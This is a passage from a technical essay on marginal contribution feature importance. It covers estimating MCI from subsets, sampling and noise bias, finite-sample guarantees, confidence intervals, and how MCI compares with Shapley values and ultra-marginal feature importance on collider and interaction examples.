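Limiting how many features can interact at once is not enough to make MCI computable from small subsets. Chen, Teng and Zhang give an example in which the value of a set is the number of pairs it contains. Explained variance produces this ν if there are 50 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is the sum of the products of all pairs. Each interaction involves only two features, but a feature adds 1 to the value of a set for every other feature already in it. Its MCI is therefore 49, while its truncated score with k =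 2 is 2. If the outcome also includes a separate feature that explains a variance of 3 by itself, truncation ranks that feature first, although it has the lowest MCI.

This weakens Catav and colleagues' argument from genetics, because interactions of at most two, three or four genes don't by themselves justify a small k. The researcher must also have reason to think that no gene becomes more and more useful as more of its partners are added.

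Biological evidence on the order of interactions is mixed. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* covers 20 datasets of measurements on many combinations of amino acids in proteins. The separate effects of the amino acids explained a median of 91% of the variance, and pairwise interactions explained nearly all the rest. But *Pervasive epistasis exposes intramolecular networks in adaptive enzyme evolution* reports that 376 of 395 pairwise interactions between mutations changed significantly depending on which other mutations were present, which is a sign of higher-order interaction. Of the 395, 44% changed at least tenfold.

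The order can also vary within one short sequence. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* analyses a sequence that affects how efficiently cells translate a gene into protein. At three neighbouring sites, a site's effect on its own explained an average of 2.6% of the variance. Pairwise interactions involving the site explained 4.8%, third-order interactions 8.4% and fourth-order interactions 5.2%.

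Interactions in real proteins can also be low-order even when each amino acid has many partners. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, third-order interactions accounted for only 2% of the variance, yet each possible amino acid at a site took part in at least 60 pairwise interactions with amino acids at other sites. The experiment varied only four sites, so if we treat each site as one feature, no feature can have more than three partners. The right k therefore depends partly on how the researcher defines the features. All of this evidence concerns mutations within a protein or a short sequence, so we can infer little from it about the activity levels of thousands of different genes.

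Extending only the subsets that already look promising would further reduce the number of models to train, but it would miss XOR entirely, because neither feature is informative alone. *Interaction models matter* considers this kind of shortcut in genetics, where researchers often look for interacting pairs only among variants that have an effect of their own. Such a search would miss some interactions found in rats, where a variant with its own effect interacts with one that has none.

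The assumptions also help less with choosing the best subset than with scoring features. If ν is 1-scopic submodular, evaluating all pairs of features gives the exact MCI scores. Under the same assumption, Chen, Teng and Zhang prove that a greedy method that adds two features at a time reaches at least 39% of the value of the best set of a given size. To guarantee more than half, the number of evaluations any method needs soon becomes unmanageable as the set grows. Their proof of this limit also uses a hidden set.

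### Proving that a score is exact

A researcher can sometimes establish that a score is exact with no assumption except that adding features never lowers ν. Let S₀ be a subset of S and S a subset of S₂, where S₂ does not contain f. Then

Δ(f, S) = ν(S with f) − ν(S) ≤ ν(S₂ with f) − ν(S₀).

Two values of ν thus give an upper limit on f's gain for every set between S₀ and S₂. If the limit is no higher than the best gain she has already found for f, she can skip the group. If it is higher, she can choose another feature and split the group into sets that contain it and sets that don't. Catav and colleagues suggest this technique, known as branch and bound.

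It works very well on XOR with 48 irrelevant features. Let r be one of the irrelevant features. Every set that r could join belongs to at least one of three groups:

- Sets without f1. The gain is at most ν(F without f1) − ν(∅) = 0.
- Sets without f2. The gain is at most ν(F without f2) − ν(∅) = 0.
- Sets with both. The gain is at most ν(F) − ν({f1, f2}) = 1 − 1 = 0.

So r scores 0, and the same four values show that the other 47 irrelevant features do too. They also determine the scores of f1 and f2. Since F without f1 has value 0, {f2} also has value 0, and adding f1 to {f2} contributes 1 bit. f1 can't contribute more, because ν(F) is 1. By symmetry, f2 also scores 1. The researcher needs only four values of ν instead of 10^15, but she first has to find out which four to compute. Here she could train 50 models that each leave out one feature and see which two perform worse. If the data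 contained copies of f1 and f2, that search would find nothing.

Catav and colleagues also give a simpler stopping test. After evaluating f's gain on all sets of up to k features, the researcher can stop if the best gain is at least as large as

max over S with |S| = k of [ν(F) − ν(S)].

Any larger set contains some S of size k, so adding f to it can't produce a gain above this limit. She has already evaluated the sets of k + 1 features that don't contain f, so she can use them to tighten the test without any new models. In the AND/OR example with k = 1, the original test puts f1's score between 0.656 and 0.906, and the tighter one lowers the upper limit to 0.75, the true score.

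The stopping test is weak on the kind of data that interests scientists. If the dataset contains k + 1 irrelevant genes other than f, those genes form a set with zero value, and the limit becomes ν(F). The test can then certify a gene only if its gain on some small set equals the value of the entire dataset. Splitting the sets into groups sometimes helps, as in the XOR example. But with the hidden set H from earlier, the limit for any group of two or more sets is higher than the true score, so the researcher can't skip any set.

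Catav and colleagues extend the test to cases where researchers have evaluated both the smallest and largest sets, so they only need to bound the gains for sets of intermediate size. Bounds that are too loose to give exact scores can still determine part of the ranking. If one gene's truncated score is higher than another's upper bound, the first gene must rank higher.

### Why the Shapley value needs more

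Marginal contribution feature importance is the largest gain a feature adds to any subset, so small subsets are enough to compute it if we know that no larger subset gives a larger gain. An upper limit on the gains from large subsets isn't enough to determine the Shapley value, which is a weighted average of the gains from all subsets.

For example, the evaluation functions ν₁(S) = |S|/50 and ν₂(S) = min(|S|, 3)/50, defined on 50 features, are both submodular. They agree on all 20,876 subsets of up to three features, after which ν₂ stops rising. Every feature has an MCI of 0.02 under both functions, but its Shapley value is 0.02 under ν₁ and 0.0012 under ν₂.

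Small subsets do determine the Shapley value if interactions above a certain order vanish completely. To define this, let the dividend of a set be the part of its value that its smaller subsets don't account for. For two features,

m({f, g}) = ν({f, g}) − ν({f}) − ν({g}),

and in general m(S) is ν(S) minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside S. A positive dividend for a pair means synergy, and a negative one means redundancy. As *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) explains, ν is k-additive if every set of more than k features has a dividend of zero. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) credits the idea to Michel Grabisch.

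The value of any set is the sum of the dividends inside it, and the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features that produce it:

φ(f) = the sum over all S containing f of m(S)/|S|.

If ν is k-additive, its values on subsets of up to k features determine every term needed to compute the Shapley values exactly. When k = 2, there are n(n + 1)/2 terms to determine, or 1,275 with 50 features (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025, *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*).

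*Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (Hu and Wang, 2023) uses large subsets as well as small ones. It explains single predictions of a model, but its formula for second-order interactions works for any 2-additive ν. In the formula's simplest form, the Shapley value is the average of the single-feature score and the ablation score. For third- and fourth-order interactions, the method needs the gains from adding a feature to sets of 0, 1, n − 2 and n − 1 features, because the large sets balance the small ones.

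The AND/OR example is almost 2-additive, with a dividend of only −0.012 bits for all three features together. Hu and Wang's average gives f1 a Shapley value of 0.649, close to the exact 0.651. But k-additivity can fail badly when features are redundant. If four identical features each reveal a 1-bit outcome, every pair has a dividend of −1, every set of three has +1, and all four together have −1. Using only single features and pairs would give each feature a Shapley value of 1 − 3/2 = −0.5 instead of 0.25. Each feature's MCI is 1, which can be found with a one-feature model.

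The outcome in this example depends on one feature in the simplest possible way, so a low-order relationship doesn't guarantee a k-additive ν. Hu and Wang avoid the problem by assuming that features a model doesn't use have no effect on the value of a set. They note that this assumption fails when one fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones.

Pelegrina and colleagues fit a k-additive function to the values of ν, which need not be k-additive itself, and read the Shapley values from the fitted function. For k up to 3, they prove that a suitably weighted fit to every subset gives the exact Shapley values of any ν. Fitting to a sample of subsets requires fewer evaluations of ν, but makes the result approximate.

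A 2-additive ν also simplifies MCI, even when the contexts are large. The gain of f on S is then ν({f}) plus the dividends of f with each feature in S, so the best context contains every feature whose dividend with f is positive:

MCI(f) = ν({f}) + the sum over all other g of max(0, m({f, g})).

In the example with the sum of all products, this formula gives the correct score of 49 from the 1,276 subsets of at most two features. It is therefore better than truncation when a researcher believes that all interactions are pairwise but that a feature may have many partners. In the AND/OR example, the formula gives f1 a score of 0.762, much closer to 0.75 than the 0.656 that truncation gives with the same models. For k-additive functions with k of 3 or more, the small subsets still determine every value of ν, but finding the best context can be a hard search problem.

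Unlike truncation, the pairwise formula can give scores that are too high. If Y = f1 XOR f2 and the features also include a copy of f1, then f2 has a dividend of 1 bit with f1 and another of 1 bit with the copy. The formula adds them and gives f2 a score of 2 bits, although Y contains only 1 bit.

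## Estimating the score from a finite dataset

So far every value of ν has been exact. A real researcher can train only some of the models, so she may never try the subset where a feature gains most, which makes its score too low. She also has a limited number of patients, so the gains she does measure contain chance errors, which tend to make the score too high.

### Sampling orderings

Catav and colleagues estimate MCI and the retrained Shapley value together, with a sampling method first used for SAGE:

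1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Train a model on the first feature, another on the first two, and so on up to the full set.
3. For each feature, record how much ν rose when the feature joined.
4. Repeat with new orderings.
5. Take the average of a feature's recorded gains as its Shapley value and the largest as its MCI.

Suppose a researcher applies this to Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3) and draws the orderings (f2, f1, f3) and (f3, f2, f1).

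| Feature | Gain in first ordering | Gain in second ordering | Average | Exact Shapley value | Largest | Exact MCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| f2 | 0.049 | 0.156 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.156 | 0.250 |
| f3 | 0.250 | 0.049 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When ν is exact, the average is unbiased, because a random ordering places each set S before f with the probability w(S) used in the Shapley formula. The largest gain is a lower bound on MCI, and it equals MCI once one of the feature's contexts has come before it in some ordering. Here that has happened for f1 and f3 but not for f2.

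How long this takes depends on how common the contexts are that give a feature its full score. If Y = f1 XOR f2 and there are 48 irrelevant features, f1 reaches its full score whenever f2 comes before it, which happens in half of the orderings. If nine copies of f1 replace the irrelevant features, f2 must come before f1 and all nine copies must come after it, which happens in one ordering out of 110. If there are 20 features and one of them reaches its full score only when exactly one particular set of ten comes before it, the chance is about one in 1.8 million per ordering.

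For 50 genes from breast cancer patients, Catav and colleagues used 2^15 = 32,768 orderings, because the rankings had stabilised by then. These orderings produce up to 1.6 million subsets, and threefold cross-validation requires three models for each. A stable ranking is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the search has found every context. In the example where an ordering has one chance in 1.8 million of finding the context, 32,768 orderings would find it less than 2% of the time, and the ranking would look stable when they missed it.

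Estimating MCI doesn't require random orderings. Catav and colleagues note in their preprint that the largest gain over any collection of subsets is a lower bound on MCI, so a researcher can add subsets she has reason to think matter, such as all the pairs in a known pathway. Adding these subsets to a Shapley estimate would bias it unless she also corrected the weights.

### How noise raises the score

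With real data, each recorded gain is the true gain plus an error. Averaging many gains cancels some of the error, but taking the largest tends to select gains with positive errors.

An irrelevant feature has a true gain of zero on every subset, so its estimated MCI is the largest of the errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the largest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.01 bits per gain, the feature would score about 0.025 bits, although its true score is 0.

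Real errors are correlated because the same patients appear in every estimate and many of the subsets overlap. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − r), because the part that all the errors share averages zero.

| Number of gains | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
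| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 32,768 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

*Expected score of an irrelevant feature, in standard errors of a single gain.*

The bias grows slowly with the number of subsets. Using more orderings therefore raises a useful feature's score towards its true value, but also pushes an irrelevant feature's score further from zero. Only more data or a less noisy estimate of ν reduces the error for irrelevant features. This bias is a likely reason Janssen and colleagues found positive MCI scores for genes whose values they had shuffled, since each score was the largest of 1,226 estimated gains.

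The bias can change the ranking because it is larger for a feature that has about the same gain on many subsets, any of which can have the largest estimate by chance. Suppose feature A gains 0.10 on each of 1,000 subsets, while feature B gains 0.15 on one subset and nothing on the rest. If the errors are independent with a standard error of 0.02, A's estimated score averages about 0.165 and B's about 0.15, so A will usually rank first even though B has the higher MCI.

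The ideal ν never falls when features are added, but an estimate from cross-validation, which tests each model on cases left out of its training, can fall. This is because a model trained on few cases fits some of the noise in each extra feature. For example, if a linear regression is trained on 100 cases with ten independent, normally distributed features and a noise variance of 1, adding a useless feature raises its average squared error on new cases from 1.112 to 1.125. If the model already has 50 features, the error rises from 2.02 to 2.06.

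So the average estimated gain of a useless feature is slightly negative, which offsets part of the upward bias. The same effect lowers the scores of useful features whose contexts are large. Scores can also come out too high. If a model does unusually badly on some subset S, perhaps because its settings don't suit S, almost any feature added to S will seem to bring a large gain, and MCI uses each feature's largest gain as its score.

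A falling ν also weakens the branch-and-bound limits on a feature's gains, because they depend on ν never falling. If each estimate of ν may be off by up to η, the researcher has to add 2η to each limit and may no longer be able to skip many subsets.

### The finite-sample theorem

Catav and colleagues prove that these errors vanish with enough data. Their theorem measures ν with 0-1 loss, which is the share of wrong predictions, and estimates it from the lowest error that any available prediction rule achieves on the sample. Let n be the number of features, and let 2^d be the largest number of rules available for any one subset. If the sample has at least

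m ≥ (2/ε²) × (d + n + log₂(2/δ))

cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature's estimated MCI is within ε of its true value.

The proof in the Catav and colleagues preprint has four steps:

1. For a single fixed rule, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value) says that the error rate in the sample differs from the true rate by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2).
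2. There are 2^n subsets with at most 2^d rules each. The probability that any of these rules is off by more than ε/2 is therefore at most 2^(n+d) times as large, and the condition on m keeps it below δ.
3. If no rule is off by more than ε/2, the lowest error rate for each subset isn't either, so each subset's contribution to a gain is accurate to within ε/2.
4. A gain is the difference between two such values, so it is accurate to within ε. If every gain is accurate to within ε, so is the largest.

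The required sample size grows only in proportion to the number of features, even though each added feature doubles the number of subsets. This is because the probability in step 1 falls exponentially as the sample grows.

The numbers are still discouraging for a dataset like the breast cancer one, with 50 genes and 571 patients. Take δ = 0.05 and assume the simplest possible class of models, with one fixed rule per subset, so that d = 0. Then

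ε = √(2 × (0 + 50 + 5.32)/571) ≈ 0.44.

To be sure that one gene truly ranks above another, the researcher would need their estimated scores to differ by more than 2ε, or 0.88. But the patients have four subtypes of cancer, so always guessing the most common subtype is wrong at most 75% of the time, and no score can exceed 0.75. The theorem therefore can't guarantee the order of any two genes. Reducing ε to 0.05 would take about 44,000 patients.

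The proof works equally well with natural logarithms, which give a slightly better figure of 0.37. Considering only subsets of up to three genes improves the figure more. There are 20,876 of these, and the same argument gives 0.22 for the truncated score (the largest gain over subsets of at most two other genes). Truncation reduces the error from noise, but it can miss a larger gain that appears only with three or more other genes.

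All these figures are worst cases. Step 2 adds up the probabilities as if no two rules went wrong together, but the errors of overlapping subsets are highly correlated. The argument also applies to the Shapley value, because if each gain is accurate to within ε, so is their average. The theorem therefore doesn't reflect the main practical difference between the two scores, which is that averaging cancels noise, while taking the maximum favors gains that noise has inflated.

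The theorem also uses a different estimate from those in the experiments. Its estimate is based on error on the same data used to select the rule. This error never rises when features are added, as long as the larger feature set keeps all the rules of the smaller one. For the breast cancer data, Catav and colleagues used cross-validated log loss, which has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. For a dataset of patients with bloodstream infections, they used the area under the ROC curve, which isn't an average over single cases.

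The theorem fits better when a researcher trains one model per subset and measures its accuracy on separate test data. Each subset then has one fixed rule, so d is zero. One simulation by Catav and colleagues used eight features and 20,000 test cases, which gives an ε below 0.04. That is small enough to be useful, since a relevant feature there could raise accuracy by almost 0.5. But the guarantee covers only the accuracy of the trained models, which may be lower than that of the best possible rules.

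### Reducing the cost

Training a model for every sampled subset takes a lot of computation, so Catav and colleagues suggest screening the subsets first. The researcher trains one model on all the features and uses a method such as SAGE to estimate each gain by averaging out the missing features. She then retrains only for the subsets with large estimated gains.

Screening can make her miss contexts, most likely for the correlated features that motivated MCI. In the earlier example where the full salary model relies only on last year's salary, the practical version of SAGE gives education a gain of zero on every subset, so she would never train the one-feature model that shows education's value.

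Another option is to reduce the computation needed for each retraining. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) trains the smaller model starting from the full model instead of from scratch, and stops early. The method is for scores that compare the full model with one smaller model, but the idea could also apply to a sequence of subsets in which each differs from the last by one feature.

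Tabular foundation models avoid retraining altogether. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. It takes the training cases and the new cases as input and outputs predictions in one pass. To evaluate a subset of features, a researcher deletes the other columns and runs the network again.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) used this to compute ablation and Shapley-based scores. They found that deleting columns should take less computation than averaging out the missing features if there are about as many new cases as training cases, because averaging requires several predictions for every case. At the time, TabPFN could handle only about 1,000 training cases.

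Later versions of TabPFN accept much larger tables. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, ran TabPFN separately on every subset of features in five real datasets. Running every subset once on one graphics processor took a total of about nine minutes for 11 features (2,048 subsets) and 11 hours for 14 features (16,384 subsets and 30,000 training cases). They were explaining an existing model's predictions, but to compute MCI, one could give TabPFN the actual outcomes instead and get an estimate of ν for every subset. This would probably require more test cases than the 162 to 250 used for these two datasets.

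As a shortcut, Olsen and Christensen also tried giving TabPFN the full table once and marking the unwanted features as missing in the new cases. This worked badly. On abalone measurements, the error was 6.5, compared with 1.14 when they deleted the columns. Even with deleted columns, TabPFN was not always the most accurate method. On a wine dataset where the model to be explained was a random forest, its error was 0.13 to 0.15, compared with 0.07 for random forests trained separately on each subset.

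For explaining data, it matters more whether such models recover the true scores. In simulations by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, tabular foundation models generally estimated single-feature, ablation and Shapley scores at least as accurately as boosted trees, with the clearest advantage for single-feature scores. The simulations didn't include MCI, which is more sensitive to errors on individual subsets. Faster models also make it easy to evaluate many more subsets, which finds more contexts but increases the upward bias.

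### Confidence intervals

A score without a margin of error is of limited use when irrelevant features can score above zero. SPVIM provides confidence intervals for Shapley values based on retraining the model, and two papers from 2026 cover Shapley scores that average out missing features.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, study the common practice of averaging the absolute values or squares of Shapley values for single predictions to get a global score. Computing this score directly from a trained model gives invalid confidence intervals, because the model's errors bias the score. The bias is negligible only if those errors shrink faster than 1/√m, where m is the sample size, which flexible models can't achieve. Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that correct for the bias. Because the absolute value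 function has a sharp corner at zero, they also replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

In the other paper, Gnasso's intervals for a version of SAGE did well in simulations. The software package *xplainfi*, however, leaves out the intervals originally proposed for SAGE because nobody has established how often they contain the true value.

All these methods have difficulty when the true importance is zero, which is often the case a scientist cares about. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) explains that standard intervals work for scores such as the ablation score when the true importance is above zero. At exactly zero, the usual normal approximation fails. One solution is to widen the interval by a small amount that shrinks as the sample grows. Another, which *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*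 recommends, is to train the full and reduced models on different data.

There appears to be no published confidence interval or significance test for MCI. Constructing one is harder because MCI is a maximum over subsets. If one subset gives a clearly larger gain than any other, a large sample will identify it, and an ordinary confidence interval for that gain should work. But when several subsets tie for the largest gain, the maximum has a sharp corner, much like the absolute value at zero, and the estimate is biased upward. An irrelevant feature is the worst case, since all its gains tie at zero. Smoothing the maximum, as Whitehouse and colleagues do for the absolute value, might help.

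A researcher can get a lower confidence limit for MCI by splitting her data. She uses one half to find the subset to which a feature seems to add the most, and the other half to estimate the gain on that subset alone. Because the second half played no part in the choice, selecting the subset doesn't inflate the estimate. MCI is at least as large as the gain on any subset, so a valid lower confidence limit for this gain is also valid for MCI. However, each step uses only half the patients, and the method gives no upper limit.

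### Software

Catav and colleagues provide a pip-installable Python package called marginal-contribution-feature-importance. Its only listed release is version 0.1.0, from May 2021. Janssen and colleagues offer an R package with basic functions for MCI and their own score, UMFI.

The R package xplainfi computes ablation scores and SAGE, tabpfn_iml by Rundel and colleagues provides explanations based on TabPFN, and Gnasso's shapCopula computes the SAGE intervals. Any program that estimates Shapley values by retraining models along random orderings can also estimate MCI if the user replaces the average of the gains with their maximum, because the sampling method records the same gains for both scores.

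## Colliders, correlated interactions and the removal of dependence

More data and better models reduce the estimation errors described in the last section, but MCI has two problems that remain even if ν is known exactly. It can give a high score to a feature unrelated to the outcome, and too low a score to a feature that interacts with another feature correlated with it.

### An unrelated feature with a high score

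Let A and Y be independent standard normal variables, and let B = A + Y. The outcome is Y and the features are A and B. A alone is useless for predicting Y. B alone explains half the variance of Y, and the two together determine Y exactly, because Y = B − A. In explained variance,

ν({A}) = 0, ν({B}) = 0.5, ν({A, B}) = 1.

A is independent of the outcome and adds 0 to the empty set, but it adds 0.5 to {B}, so its MCI is 0.5 and its Shapley value is 0.25. B has an MCI of 1 and a Shapley value of 0.75.

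B is a collider, a variable caused by two others. Knowing its value makes its independent causes informative about each other. For example, if B is 2 and A is 0, Y must be 2. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* gives a medical example. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, and doctors recommend gum to people with earaches. The dataset records gum and earaches but not smoking. Earaches are unrelated to cancer, but a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to be a smoker, and so more likely to get cancer. Earaches therefore get a positive score once the data include gum.

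The unrelated feature's score can approach the total variance of the outcome. If B = 3A + Y, B alone explains only 10% of the variance of Y, and A adds the other 90%. A third feature C, equal to Y plus independent noise of variance 1, explains half the variance by itself and has an MCI of 0.5. MCI therefore ranks the unrelated feature A, with a score of 0.9, above C.

Switching to Shapley values lowers A's score but can't bring it to zero, since the same features score zero under both methods. Measuring more features doesn't help either, because the elimination axiom implies that A's MCI can never fall once B is in the data.

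### How redundancy hides synergy

For the second problem, let a, b and s be independent fair coin tosses. Feature f1 contains a and s, feature f2 contains b and s, and the outcome has two parts, a XOR b and s. On its own, f1 provides 1 bit of information about the outcome by revealing s. When f2 is already known, f1 adds no information about s, but a can now be combined with b to give a XOR b, so f1 again contributes 1 bit. Its MCI is therefore 1.

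That seems too low, because f1 helps with both parts of the outcome. It gets credit for s only when f2 is absent and for the XOR only when f2 is present. In terms of the earlier identity, f1 and f2 have one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, which cancel. If the researcher had recorded b and s as separate features instead of combining them in f2, f1 would have gained 2 bits when added to {b}. So MCI depends on how the researcher groups measurements into features.

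Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, discuss an outcome of this kind. They study Hi-Fi, a method whose information-theoretic version splits a feature's MCI into three parts:

- The smallest gain over any subset counts as unique information.
- The single-feature score minus the smallest gain counts as redundancy.
- MCI minus the single-feature score counts as synergy.

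For f1 the parts are 1, 0 and 0, so Hi-Fi detects neither the redundancy nor the synergy. Van Santen and colleagues prove that with two features, Hi-Fi gives the smallest amounts of redundancy and synergy compatible with ν. Both could be larger by the same amount without changing ν on any subset.

Real-valued features can have the same problem. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) compares two outcomes, each with two standard normal features. In the first case, the features are independent and Y = X1 + X2. In the second, their correlation is 0.5 and Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1X2. In both cases, each feature alone explains half the variance and the pair explains all of it. Adding a feature therefore always explains another half of the variance, so MCI and the Shapley value are both 0.5 for each feature.

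König and colleagues separate the two effects by fitting the best model that sums one function of each feature. They attribute what this model can't explain to the interaction. By their formula, the interaction in the second case adds 26% of the variance, and the overlap between the features subtracts 26%. No score computed only from ν on subsets of the original features can distinguish this case from one with no interaction or overlap.

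### Ultra-marginal feature importance

Janssen and colleagues designed ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI) to fix both problems. MCI looks for a good context among the existing subsets. UMFI instead makes one context by transforming the other features until they contain no information about f. Janssen and colleagues call the transformed set optimal if it meets three conditions. Writing it as S_f:

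1. S_f is a function of the original features, so it brings in no outside information.
2. S_f is independent of f.
3. S_f and f together carry as much information about the outcome as the original features did.

The score is the gain from adding f to this set:

UMFI(f) = ν(S_f with f) − ν(S_f).

To measure the importance of a feature f, the researcher removes the dependence on f from the other features, trains one model on the result and a second on the result plus f, and subtracts the first model's estimate of ν from the second's. This takes two models per feature, or 100 for 50 genes, far fewer than MCI needs even when contexts are small.

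In the coin example, removing the dependence on f1 takes s out of f2 and leaves b. Alone, b is worth nothing, but b and f1 together are worth 2 bits, so f1 scores 2.

In the collider example, the part of B that depends on A is A itself. Subtracting it leaves B − A = Y, which explains all the variance of Y, so A adds nothing and scores 0. To score B, one removes A's dependence on B. The best prediction of A from B is B/2, and subtracting it from A leaves (A − Y)/2, which is independent of B and explains half the variance of Y. Adding B explains the other half, so B scores 0.5.

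| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ablation score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| MCI | 0.5 | 1 |
| UMFI | 0 | 0.5 |

UMFI also distinguishes the two cases from König and colleagues. In the first, the features are already independent and each scores 0.5. In the second, subtracting half of X1 from X2 leaves a variable that on its own explains only 7% of the variance, so X1 scores 0.93, and by symmetry so does X2. UMFI can distinguish the cases because it evaluates ν on new variables as well as on the original ones.

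When ν is mutual information, the earlier identity shows what the transformation achieves. Since f and S_f share no information, the redundancy term disappears:

UMFI(f) = I(f; Y) + I(f; S_f | Y).

The score is the single-feature score plus the synergy between f and the transformed features, with nothing subtracted.

Removing dependence does not always solve the collider problem. In the collider example, the earlier method of Du and colleagues gives A 0.25 and B 0.75, the same as the Shapley values. Their method transforms all the features at once, while UMFI evaluates the original feature f and transforms only the others.

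### Regression and optimal transport

The methods that Janssen and colleagues use to remove dependence come from research on fairness in AI, where developers may want to remove every trace of race from the data they use to predict whether someone will reoffend.

The simpler method is linear regression. For each other feature x, the researcher fits the line x = β₀ + β₁f and keeps only the residual, the part of x that the line doesn't predict. The residual always has zero correlation with f. If the features are jointly normal, the residual is also independent of f, and no information is lost because x can be recovered from f and the residual. For other data, some dependence can remain. For example, if f has a standard normal distribution and x = f², the slope is zero and regression only subtracts a constant from x, so f still completely determines the residual.

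The second method, optimal transport, works with ranks. Suppose f is education and x is last year's salary. A graduate who earned more than 80% of graduates is assigned the salary at the 80th percentile of the whole population, and so is a non-graduate who earned more than 80% of non-graduates. After this change, salaries have the same distribution at every level of education, so they are independent of it. The name comes from the problem of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. In one dimension, the solution is to match percentiles. With real data, the researcher has to estimate the ranks. Janssen and colleagues divide the cases into groups of 150 with similar values of f, fit a regression within each group and rank the residuals.

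Both methods transform the other features one at a time, so f may still depend on several of them together. Suppose x1 and x2 are fair coin tosses, f = x1 XOR x2, and Y = f. Each toss alone is independent of f, so neither method changes anything. But the two tosses together determine f, so f scores 0 even though it equals Y. A version called chaining avoids this by making each feature independent of both f and the features already transformed. It takes much more computation, and Janssen and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

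### The axioms behind UMFI

Janssen and colleagues propose three axioms for scores that explain data:

1. Elimination: removing a feature never raises the score of another. They take this axiom from MCI.
2. Invariance to redundant information: adding a feature computed from existing ones changes no existing score, and an exact duplicate gets the same score as the original.
3. Blood relation: a feature has a positive score if and only if it is a blood relative of the outcome in the full causal graph, including unmeasured variables.

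Two variables are blood relatives if one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or if they have a common cause. In a collider, A and Y are like two parents who are related only through their child B, so they are not blood relatives, and A should score 0. The axiom does not restrict credit to causes of Y. Janssen and colleagues argue that such a restriction would be impossible, because the chain X → Z → Y, in which X causes Y, implies the same pattern of dependence as X ← Z → Y, in which Z causes both.

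Their main theorem is that UMFI computed with linear regression satisfies the first two axioms if the features and outcome are jointly normal and ν is a positive linear function of mutual information. It also satisfies the third if the data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that any two variables connected by an open path in the graph are associated. Faithfulness fails if, for instance, a drug raises blood pressure through one route and lowers it by exactly as much through another.

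The proof for blood relation has three steps:

1. UMFI is zero exactly when f is independent of Y given S_f. Because f is also independent of S_f, this is the same as f being independent of Y and S_f taken together.
2. For jointly normal variables, f is independent of the two together whenever it is independent of each one separately. It is always independent of S_f, so UMFI is zero exactly when f and Y are independent.
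3. Under faithfulness, f and Y are independent exactly when they are not blood relatives.

Without normality, only half of the second step holds. A score of zero still implies that f and Y are independent, so with ideal removal and faithful data a blood relative never scores zero. But an unrelated feature may get a positive score.

The single-feature score I(f; Y) satisfies the same axioms without assuming normality, which weakens the theorem's support for UMFI. This score depends only on f and Y, so adding or removing other features can't change it, and a duplicate of f gets the same score. It is positive exactly when f and Y are associated, which under faithfulness means that they are blood relatives. For jointly normal data and explained variance, UMFI and the single-feature score are identical, because f is uncorrelated with S_f. Their explained variances therefore add, and f's gain is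 its squared correlation with Y. The practical case for UMFI thus rests on data with interactions, which the normality condition excludes.

### Should A count as important?

MCI's marginal contribution axiom requires a feature's score to be at least as high as its ablation score, so A must get at least 0.5. The blood relation axiom requires A to get 0. No score can satisfy both axioms, so Janssen and colleagues left out marginal contribution.

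MCI is positive if a feature is associated with the outcome in any context, while UMFI is meant to be positive only if the feature is associated with the outcome by itself. The two scores should therefore differ for A, which has no association with Y by itself but a strong one given B. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, hold that no single score can show more than one kind of association. They describe a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers, who may want to know which of them are associated with a disease, or which she has to measure to predict it as well as possible.

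One argument in favour of MCI is that A does help to predict Y when B is known, so a researcher who already has B would be right to collect A. The control probe in the earlier example helps in the same way when combined with a gene's reading. UMFI also gives the gene itself less credit. In the earlier suppressor example, x2 explained 1% of the variance alone and all of it together with the noise x1. If those variables are treated as jointly normal, x2 gets a UMFI score of 0.01, although x2 contains the whole signal.

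A scientist who used MCI's ranking to choose experiments would waste money on A, since changing A has no effect on Y. I think this objection to MCI is decisive when the score is meant to suggest causes. But UMFI only partly avoids it. UMFI gives B a score of 0.5, even though B is a result of Y and changing it has no effect on Y either.

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* proves that reasonable demands conflict in two other ways. The first conflict is between MCI's axioms and local-global consistency, which requires both ν and the scores for a population to be averages over its members. The earlier example with two individuals illustrates this conflict.

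The second theorem concerns data and models. Suppose a score must be the same for the data as for any model that predicts the data perfectly, and must also have some basic properties of Shapley values:

1. Take two identical features that each determine the outcome. One perfect model can use only the first, and another only the second.
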